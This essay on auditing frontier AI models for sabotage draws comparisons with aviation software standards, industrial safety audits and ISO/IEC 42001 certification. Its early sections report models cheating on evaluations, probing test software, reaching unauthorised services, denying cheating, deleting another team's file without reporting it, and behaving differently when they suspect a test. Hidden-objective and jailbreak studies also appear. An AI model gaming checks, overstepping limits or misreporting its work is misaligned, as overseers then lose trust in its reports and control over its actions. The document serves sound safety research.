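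Anthropic published a figure based on the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains how the company arrived at it. An automated investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of a behavioral audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made.

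| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages describe audits, which contain many contrived situations, so they are not estimates of how often the model suspects a test in ordinary work. They also depend on a judge's reading of imperfect tools. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test could behave better, as most people assume, or worse, for example by taking more liberties with a company it believes is imaginary.

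The important property for an audit is that the model acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. A model with this property could recognize every test and still be safe, so a high rate of test awareness is more a reason to distrust the results than evidence of bad behavior.

Suppose that testers run 10,000 trials, discard the 43% in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice, and find no failures in the remaining 5,700. The upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.03% to about 0.05%. But the discarded trials probably aren't a random sample. A scenario in which the model could easily steal its own weights unobserved looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so the discarded trials could include most of those relevant to catastrophic risk.

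### Cheating as a test case

Testers have still found misconduct. They have learned the most about reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's automatic check while violating the task's purpose. For example, a programming agent might edit the test its code is supposed to pass.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from cybersecurity tasks in which models had to break into simulated systems to find a hidden string of characters. The rules limited which systems they could access. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), all five models tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for leaked answers. In one run, a configuration mistake had made the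 task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code that reached internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert.

Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated was not enough, because they did not always admit it. Reading their written reasoning also missed some cases. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute used an AI monitor to review each run, checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar caveat for its own figures on cheating. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but it presents the totals as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

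*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on an unreliable monitor by planting shortcuts in a standard set of programming tasks so that a program can check whether the agent took one. This removes much of the doubt about whether the agent cheated in a given run. But it counts only the planted shortcuts, so a low score doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating.

The broadest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, released in early December 2026 by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. It covers 20 models and reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another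 team was using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. A company could sensibly use it to choose an agent, and no inspection of the developers' procedures would have revealed it. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. Faisal notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which stretches nearly from GPT-6.2 Sol's rate to Gemini 4 Neon's.

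The lowest score is also limited evidence that an agent won't cheat. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. Even with a score of 0%, if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of work situations, the 3/n rule would still allow up to about 12% of such situations to provoke cheating.

A good score on one test also does not predict a good score on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra got past the safeguards 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 of them. An auditor could state such a rate with some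 confidence, and a regulator could decide whether it was acceptable, but no one can yet do the same for sabotage.

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating in 2026, attributing the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Searching for an objective that someone planted

Besides a model's cheating rate, auditors would like to know why it cheats, because carelessness needs a different remedy from the pursuit of a goal of the model's own. To test whether an audit can detect such a goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know.

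Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers first taught their language model about supposed errors in these scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited errors that the training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just specific habits.

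Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then looked for anything concerning. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and used interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

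Three successes in three attempts is encouraging but weak evidence, because by reasoning similar to that behind the 3/n rule, the true success rate could be as low as 37%. The experiment also favored the auditors because the training data they could search included the documents used to teach the objective. There might be no such documents for a goal that emerged by accident during training.

In later experiments, AI agents did the search, which they can repeat many times. In a July 2025 study by Anthropic, a single agent identified the planted objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

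*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended auditing tests to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. The behaviors included secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Auditing success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Models that had learned the behavior from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training a model harder against confessing made it harder to audit. Some tools that worked well alone did little to help the auditing agent meant to use them.

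*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. On a benchmark that required agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with the tool did better than those without it. Some succeeded without seeing the training data, which matters for outside auditors, who may not get that data.

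These success rates let a reader estimate how much a clean audit should reduce suspicion of a model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If their method catches 42% of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. If it catches 13%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. But the calculation holds only if objectives that arise naturally are about as easy to find as planted ones, and no one knows whether they are. Few process audits have comparable success rates, because nobody plants a defective safety procedure to see whether the auditors will notice.

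### What interpretability can support

If researchers could read a model's goals directly from its internals, an auditor would need far fewer tests. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working toward a full account of how a network's parts combine to produce its behavior, but a complete account has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had turned toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

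Partial methods have made more progress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool with two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part takes an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point, and describes it in words. The other is trained to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the internal state. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

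An auditor should be careful with these descriptions because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nothing in the training directly rewards them for being truthful or even readable. The researchers found that the descriptions grew more informative anyway, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Without such a check, a description is more a lead to investigate than an established result.

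Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defense. They seem best suited to investigating something that has already gone wrong, when staff know which transcript to examine and want to know what the model was "thinking". For example, Anthropic's analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. Showing that a model has no dangerous goal is much harder, because the tool would have to detect every form such a goal could take.

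Meanwhile, the simpler method of reading what a model writes while it reasons may be becoming less effective. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey cites this as a reason to quickly improve the tools for examining a model's internals. An auditor who relied on written reasoning in 2025 may need those tools to stay as confident as before.

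### Which claims an auditor can test

"This model will not sabotage its developer's work" bundles together several claims, and some are much easier to test than others.

| Claim about a model | Testable now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes cheats or commits sabotage | Yes | One confirmed case settles it |
| It cheats far more often than another model on tasks like these | Yes | Large differences show up in a modest number of runs |
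| A known type of attack gets past its safeguards about 3% of the time | Yes | Testers can repeat the attack against the current version |
| It fails in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary tasks | In part | This takes 3,000 clean trials that resemble real use, and a monitor that catches the failures |
| It behaves the same when it suspects a test | In part | Tools can detect some suspicion, but its effect on behavior is harder to measure |
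| It took a particular action for a particular reason | In part | Internal readouts give leads, which other methods have to confirm |
| It has no hidden objective like those planted in experiments | In part | Auditors with deep access find some of these and miss others |
| It would commit sabotage in fewer than one in ten million tasks | No | Testers would need 30 million realistic trials that the model does not recognize as tests |
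| It has no hidden objective of any kind | No | Nobody knows how many kinds the available methods miss |
| Its next version will behave the same way | No | Testers have to examine the new version |

An auditor can often make a claim testable by narrowing it. An auditor cannot verify that a model will never sabotage research, but could report that a named version committed no detected sabotage in 5,000 simulated research tasks, that the monitor caught 80% of the sabotage planted to check it, and that the model showed signs of suspecting a test in a third of the runs. Given these results, the sabotage rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, or higher if the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

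## Process evidence in safety engineering

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. No one can test a program long enough to show that it meets the standard of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so regulators ask for more development work and more records of that work when a failure would be more serious.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows where the figure could come from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of catastrophe. To avoid them all over those 10 million hours, each can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour. Modern fleets fly far more hours, but regulators have kept the number.

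### How the standards grade the work

Regulators accept the DO-178C guidelines as one way for a manufacturer to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. The guidelines sort software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, and set objectives for each level, such as carrying out a review, running a certain kind of test or writing a plan. The counts below are from the 1992 version, DO-178B, which had the same five levels.

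| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | | 28 |
| E | None | | 0 |

The amount of work required is only loosely related to the tolerable failure rate. Level A software is supposed to fail one-hundredth as often as level B software, but it has to meet only one more objective. People outside the development team must also do more of the checking.

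IEC 61508 is a more general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that stops a factory robot when somebody comes near. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to a dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours, and SIL 4 to one every 100 million to 1 billion hours.

Engineers can often estimate whether hardware meets these figures, because relays and sensors wear out at rates they can measure. Software instead fails when circumstances expose a mistake that was there from the start. IEC 61508 therefore lists software development techniques and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the SIL. One example is formal methods, which use mathematics to specify or prove what a program does. For writing a program's requirements, the standard makes no recommendation about them at SIL 1, recommends them at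 SILs 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4.

DO-178C warns that developing software to one of its levels does not give that software a failure rate, and that safety assessors can't use the levels as they would use hardware failure rates.

### What the assessor of one program sees

Suppose a program controls an airliner's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward to slow the plane after landing. If they deployed in the air, the plane could crash, so the program belongs in level A. Its assessor would see:

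- the plans for developing and checking the program
- the written requirements, with links from each one to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it
- records of reviews of the requirements, design and code, including who did them and whether they were independent of the developers
- test results, with a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised
- configuration records showing which version the testers had

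Rushby explains that in the United States, the assessor is often one of the manufacturer's own engineers, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who reviews the work at several stages instead of only at the end.

The tests at level A must meet a demanding criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Say the reversers should deploy only if the pilot has pulled a lever and the wheels are on the ground. The testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In three separate tests, the reversers must deploy when both conditions hold, stay shut when only the lever condition fails, and stay shut when only the wheel condition fails.

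Rushby points out that this criterion has two benefits besides making the testing thorough. Testers must derive their tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so the requirements must be nearly as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no requirement calls for, which might have unintended effects. A manufacturer that replaced these tests with another thorough method could lose both benefits without realizing it, because DO-178B does not state the purpose of most objectives.

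An assessor learns a good deal about the program itself from this evidence, but nearly all of it concerns whether the program meets its requirements. If the requirements let the program rely on a single wheel sensor, and the sensor sticks, a program that met every objective could still deploy the reversers in flight. A separate safety analysis of the whole aircraft is meant to catch such errors in the requirements.

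The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a hazard analysis is wrong. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In each, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the plane was close to a stall. The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had underestimated the consequences of a false reading and had not classed the failure as catastrophic.

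### Whether careful work predicts fewer failures

Aviation's targets are failure rates, but the objectives in DO-178B are about correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. He finds an answer in work by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino.

A program with no faults will never fail, however long it runs. An assessor can therefore ask how likely it is that the program has no faults at all, instead of trying to estimate how often it fails. Let q be the probability that it has a fault, and f the chance that a faulty version fails in any given hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is then

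(1 − q) + q(1 − f)^n

If an assessor is 99% sure that a program has no faults, it has at least a 99% chance of running without failure for the life of the fleet, whether that is 10 million hours or 10 billion. This is much better than the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini would give a program known only to have run for that long already. A program with faults is less likely to survive a longer period, but the probability that the program has no faults doesn't depend on how long it runs. Extra reviews and tests are useful because they reduce the probability that it has faults.

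The weak point is the 99% figure, which is somebody's judgment. To check it, researchers would need to count how many programs developed the same way later turned out to have faults.

The argument also provides little assurance about a frontier AI model. Almost every model misbehaves in response to some prompt, so q is close to 1 and the first term is close to 0. No one has a full set of requirements for a model's disposition, and no one can trace a requirement such as "do not sabotage research" to particular weights. The argument could still work for simple software around the model, such as a program that blocks its access to the internet, because engineers can write down what that program should do and examine every line.

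Even for ordinary software, critics doubted that anyone had shown the levels to work. In a 2001 paper, McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, examined how much evidence there was that risk varies with the level. He suggested relying more on evidence about the software itself. For the reversers, that might be a proof that the program can't send the command to deploy while the sensors show the plane in the air. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that the usual argument that software is fit for use relies mainly on the standards, with tests and other evidence in support.

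A US National Research Council committee reached a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It complained that evidence was widely lacking on how often software fails, which development methods work, and whether certification helps. The report recommends that developers make a "dependability case", an explicit argument that a system has the properties people need from it. Most of the support would come from tests and analysis, but the committee thought the case would inevitably rely on evidence about the development process too. For instance, a proof about the reverser program is of little use if nobody can show that the aircraft carries the version the proof was about. The committee also suggested that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as making it.

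The FAA later worked with NASA and industry on the Overarching Properties, an alternative to the long list of objectives. An applicant would have to show that the specified behavior is what people want, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The 737 MAX software would have had trouble meeting the first requirement. But the properties only set out what an applicant must argue, and someone still has to judge whether the argument is good.

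Explicit arguments can also become rituals. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Rushby uses this example to illustrate a risk of custom-made arguments. A company may have written its safety case more or less alone, whereas a shared standard draws on the experience of a whole industry.

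Supporters of the standards can point to aviation's record. When Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. The 737 MAX crashes are exceptions only if wrong requirements count as software error, and even counting them, software has a very good record in airliners.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to DO-178B. Rushby thinks its requirements are sound, but he also credits the careful investigation of every accident, the small number of experienced manufacturers, and close collaboration between aircraft makers and their suppliers. Airliners also change slowly, in generations 10 or 20 years apart, which gave the standards time to keep up. DO-178C came 19 years after DO-178B. *What is DO-178C?*, by the programming-tool vendor AdaCore, reports that a major part of the revision dealt with three technologies that had matured in the meantime.

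Frontier AI has few of aviation's advantages. Developers replace their strongest models within months, and none has decades of accident investigations to learn from. Aviation's record is therefore decent evidence that process requirements can work once an industry has learned from experience which processes matter, but AI developers are still learning this, so the record is poor evidence that such requirements would work for them.

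### The audit before the Longford explosion

Safety auditors in heavy industry usually examine a whole organization instead of a single program. One of the best-documented failures of such an audit came before an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, on September 25, 1998. The explosion killed two workers, injured eight others, and left much of the state without gas for about two weeks.

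That morning, the plant's warm-oil pumps stopped, and the operators could not restart them. Without the circulating oil, parts of the plant cooled to about −48°C, and the steel of a heat exchanger became brittle. The operators saw ice on pipes that were normally hot but did not recognize the danger. When they restored the flow of warm oil, the exchanger broke open and released gas, which ignited.

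Esso ran the plant under a management system from its parent company, Exxon. The system had 11 elements, including risk assessment, training and incident investigation, and experts widely considered it world-class. An outside team assessed Esso's use of the system in March and April 1998 and concluded that Esso had applied it successfully and that its managers were closely involved.

The Royal Commission that investigated the explosion found conditions at the plant very different from those the assessors had reported. The operating manual did not mention a loss of warm oil, explain how to shut down or restart that part of the plant, or give safe temperatures for the exchanger. The people standing around a leaking exchanger nearby that day had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, but none of them knew the risk. The commission could only conclude that the assessors' method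 was flawed.

*An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) reports that auditors examined the incident reporting system without noticing that staff did not use it for serious upsets in the plant's operation. Esso measured safety by injuries that made people miss work, so staff reported events that might cause a fall or a cut. A month before the explosion, after the audit, the warm oil stopped flowing and ice formed on the pipes, but nobody reported it. Hopkins argues that if someone had, the investigation would have led to a procedure for exactly this situation.

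The auditors also missed that Esso had never done a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, of the oldest gas plant on the site, where the explosion later happened. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too far. Esso had done one for each of the two newer gas plants in 1994, and it planned and budgeted for one at the oldest plant every year from 1995 to 1998. Hopkins blames cost-cutting for the failure to do it, while the commission said it had heard no satisfactory reason. The commission thought it inconceivable that the study would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident.

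Good paperwork partly hid bad practice at Longford, but a more careful process audit would have caught much of it. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, counts some 140 manuals and documents in the management system. He reports the criticism that the system had become an end in itself, so that people took improving it to mean improving safety. However, the missing study was in Esso's own budgets, and the operating manual broke the company's own guidelines. An auditor who compared the records with the rules should have noticed both.

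An auditor could also have asked a few operators what they would do if the warm oil stopped. This would have tested whether the plant could cope with the hazard rather than whether it had a training program.

### When the auditors do find the problem

Reviewers had repeatedly warned of problems at BP's Texas City refinery before an explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005. During start-up, staff overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid spilled out of a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum and others like it had been involved in eight serious incidents since 1994, and BP had not effectively reported or investigated them. Audits between 2002 and 2004 described poor awareness of hazards at the refinery, and outside auditors in 2003 and 2004 found its incident investigation system inadequate.

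Better detection would not have been enough at Texas City, because someone with authority also had to act on the auditors' findings. Allford notes in *The process safety audit* that critics singled out auditing after both this disaster and the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England later that year. He asks in the subtitle whether the audit has become "a corporate comfort blanket", which is close to Power's complaint.

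To see how often such failures recur, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, went through 44 reports on major accidents. They collected statements about what an audit could have done but did not, such as a claim that auditors would have found a fault if they had looked at a certain valve. From these they identified nine kinds of failure, which they put into four groups:

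- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards, either because they concentrated on paperwork or because they missed a threat while praising the organization.

Hutchinson and colleagues call that last combination "failing silently", and Longford is a good example. Texas City is closer to the failure to act on known problems.

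These results show how audits fail but not how often, because audits that prevent accidents produce no accident reports. Hood and colleagues made the same objection to the thesis of an audit explosion. Investigators also know which valve failed, while the auditor had thousands to consider. No one can rerun events to check whether a different audit would have prevented the accident, and Hopkins acknowledges that his own claims about this are speculative.

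*Audit masquerade*, another 2024 paper by the same three researchers, avoided part of this bias by starting from audits instead of accidents. They examined what 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organization to make, would each do about safety. They found a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Asked on the podcast The Safety of Work whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends." He said some audits were badly suited to exploring people's daily work and its risks.

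The study is better evidence about ordinary audits than a collection of disasters is, but it shows what auditors asked for, not whether fewer people were hurt afterwards. Corrections to paperwork can also matter a lot. At Longford, a page in the operating manual on what to do when the warm oil stopped, and an hour spent teaching it to the operators, might have saved two lives.

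## Management system certificates, from ISO 9001 to ISO/IEC 42001

The assessors who praised Esso before the Longford explosion were checking the plant against a management system from Esso's parent company. A company that wants to reassure outsiders can instead build its system to a published international standard and hire a certification firm to audit it. The best-known such standard is ISO 9001, for quality. Several frontier AI developers now hold certificates under a closely related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI.

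### One template for brake parts, pollution and AI

ISO 9001 dates from 1987 and was largely meant to help buyers who could not watch their suppliers work. A carmaker, for example, wants the thousandth brake part to match the first. Under the standard, the supplier writes down how it makes and inspects the parts, keeps records, and looks for the cause when a batch turns out badly. The carmaker's contract, not the standard, sets how strong a part must be, and the carmaker can measure the parts on delivery.

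ISO 14001 applied the same approach to the environment in 1996. A company chooses its own environmental targets, commits to obeying the law, and reviews its progress. The standard sets no limits on emissions, but governments do, and inspectors can measure what a factory emits.

ISO later gave its management system standards a common structure, with identical clause numbers, titles and core text. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, uses this structure (ISO/IEC, 2023), which makes it easier to adopt for a company that already holds a certificate in quality or information security. The shared text is very general. For example, an AI developer has to determine whether climate change is relevant to its management system.

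The template therefore developed in settings where somebody outside the company could measure the result. A carmaker would send back a bad batch of brake parts even if the supplier was certified. No customer or inspector can yet check a model's disposition the way a carmaker can check brake parts, so it matters much more that the standard sets no required result.

ISO/IEC 42001 also predates most work on frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as mainly addressing narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the first review would be due around the end of 2028.

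### From scope to certificate

An AI developer that wants a certificate begins by choosing the scope, the part of the organization that its AI management system will cover. It has to consider its legal duties and the needs of customers and others, but it sets the boundary itself and documents it. It might include the products it sells and leave out models that only its own staff use, although those are the models best placed to sabotage its research.

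Next, the developer assesses its risks and decides how to treat them. It also assesses how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and sets its own objectives. ISO/IEC defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its plans and gets the results it planned, so a developer with modest plans could have a very effective management system.

The developer then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies the ones it includes or leaves out. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The developer may add its own or decide that some don't apply. A certificate usually names the version of the statement it is based on. For instance, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere refers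 to version 1.2, dated four months before the certificate. Anyone who wants to know which controls the developer presented to the auditors needs the statement as well as the certificate.

The certification firm audits in two stages. In stage 1, its auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by a compliance services vendor, notes that this stage shows that somebody has designed a system, not that the system runs. In stage 2, the auditors visit, in person or partly by video, interview staff, and compare a sample of records with the procedures.

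Sampling can miss a lot. Suppose the developer made 40 releases last year and skipped the required impact assessment for four of them. If the auditors pick five releases at random, the chance that they see none of the four is about 57%. Good auditors don't pick entirely at random, and they may go straight to a release known to have been rushed, but they still see only a small part of the year's work.

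The auditors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, a major nonconformity is one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. The company has to fix it, and the certifier has to verify the fix, before issuing a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the company only needs a plan to fix it that the certifier accepts.

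Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a fuller audit for renewal. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that Amazon's auditors had no findings in November 2025. A certification firm can suspend or withdraw a certificate, or narrow its scope.

When the certification firm EY CertifyPoint (2026) re-issued Google Cloud's ISO 9001 certificate in July, it noted that the audit relied on samples and that the certificate is therefore "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. The certificate covers software development, deployment and customer support for business customers, within limits that Google defined in its manual. Under its terms, Google may not use the certificate to label products.

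### Checking the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so customers look for an accredited certification firm, meaning one whose competence and independence another body has checked. The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States accredits Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic. This is the regress of mistrust that Power described, and here it usually stops at the accreditation body.

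For AI, accreditors can now also use ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) says it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 because auditors need specialized knowledge of AI. The table of contents (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists about three pages on specific technical competence, while nearly half of the standard's 31 pages cover how long an audit should take. Rules on audit length are useful because audit firms that compete on price have a reason to cut audit days.

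ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025. Amazon, Google and Anthropic had announced their first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates between November 2024 and January 2025, so their initial audits took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. Auditors can apply it in later surveillance and renewal audits.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not change what a certificate means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate attests that the holder has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that the standard for certification firms makes the same point.

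### What satisfies one control

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, is the closest to the sabotage problem. It requires an organization to define and document the measures it will use to verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them. In a comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with its own AI risk framework, NIST matches the guidance for this control to "organizational practices" that enable testing, identify incidents and share information.

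A developer could satisfy the control for sabotage with a test plan that requires 200 simulated research tasks before each release, blocks the release if any sabotage is confirmed, and names the person who decides. The auditor would check a few releases against the plan. Interviews might show whether the named person had read the results before deciding.

Even if everything is in order, 200 clean tasks are compatible with sabotage in up to 1.5% of similar tasks, by the 3/n rule. The control doesn't specify how many tasks to run, how realistic they must be, or what to do if the model recognizes them as tests. An auditor with the right background might object that 200 is too few, but the standard gives no figure to support the objection.

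The control still helps. Without a written release rule, a developer can decide after seeing the results that a little sabotage is acceptable, and the control makes that harder to do quietly. ISO/IEC also acknowledges in its definition of a control that a control may not have the intended effect.

To get more information from the same audit records, *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks the standard's main clauses into 159 questions. For each answer, it records whether the company conformed, then scores how well the company put the practice to work, monitored it, improved it, and connected it to other parts of the system. In a test on an invented operator of self-driving vehicles, 89.9% of the audit entries conformed, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the high-assurance category. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other reasonable definitions of the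 category.

The company was imaginary, so these figures don't measure how real certified companies perform, but they show how much can remain unresolved after a pass, even before anyone tests the product. Surve and colleagues say their method works only from management records and can't replace technical tests. They use it to decide where those tests are most needed.

### What frontier developers have had certified

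Anthropic (2025) called itself one of the first frontier AI companies to get the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It fairly described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for handling AI risks. It also listed testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. An auditor would have checked that the company has such testing, but a casual reader could easily conclude that the auditor had confirmed the behavior itself.

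The announcement names no products and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describe the scope of those developers' certificates.

| Company | What its own pages give as the scope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No products in the announcement; Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products |
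| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as both producer and provider |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; a separate announcement by Microsoft adds Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, as Patil lists them |

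OpenAI's scope is the only one in the table that mentions the company's models in general. Google's lists products through which customers use Gemini but does not mention training it. Amazon's includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to large language models, and Textract, which reads text from scanned documents. The same certificate covers both, although a failure in one could be far worse than in the other.

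Google Cloud notes that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls". This allows a document scanner and a frontier model to be certified to the same standard, but it also makes certificates hard to compare. Two developers could both be certified even if only one of them tests for sabotage.

A certificate might still address some gaps in developers' own safety frameworks. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that most of the frameworks covered only vaguely, or not at all, whether the people responsible for managing risk would have enough resources, which is a prominent requirement in the standards. The frameworks also had concrete features that the standards lacked, such as levels of dangerous capability that trigger new precautions. The comparison mostly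 left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system. But that standard has clauses on resources, internal audit and review by top management, so an auditor checking compliance with it would at least have to ask about resources.

### Whether certified companies do better

No published study has yet compared the safety of AI models from certified and uncertified developers. Such a study would be hard to do because there are so few frontier developers, and several of them hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Researchers have had much longer to study ISO 9001 and ISO 14001.

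David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment, total payroll and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

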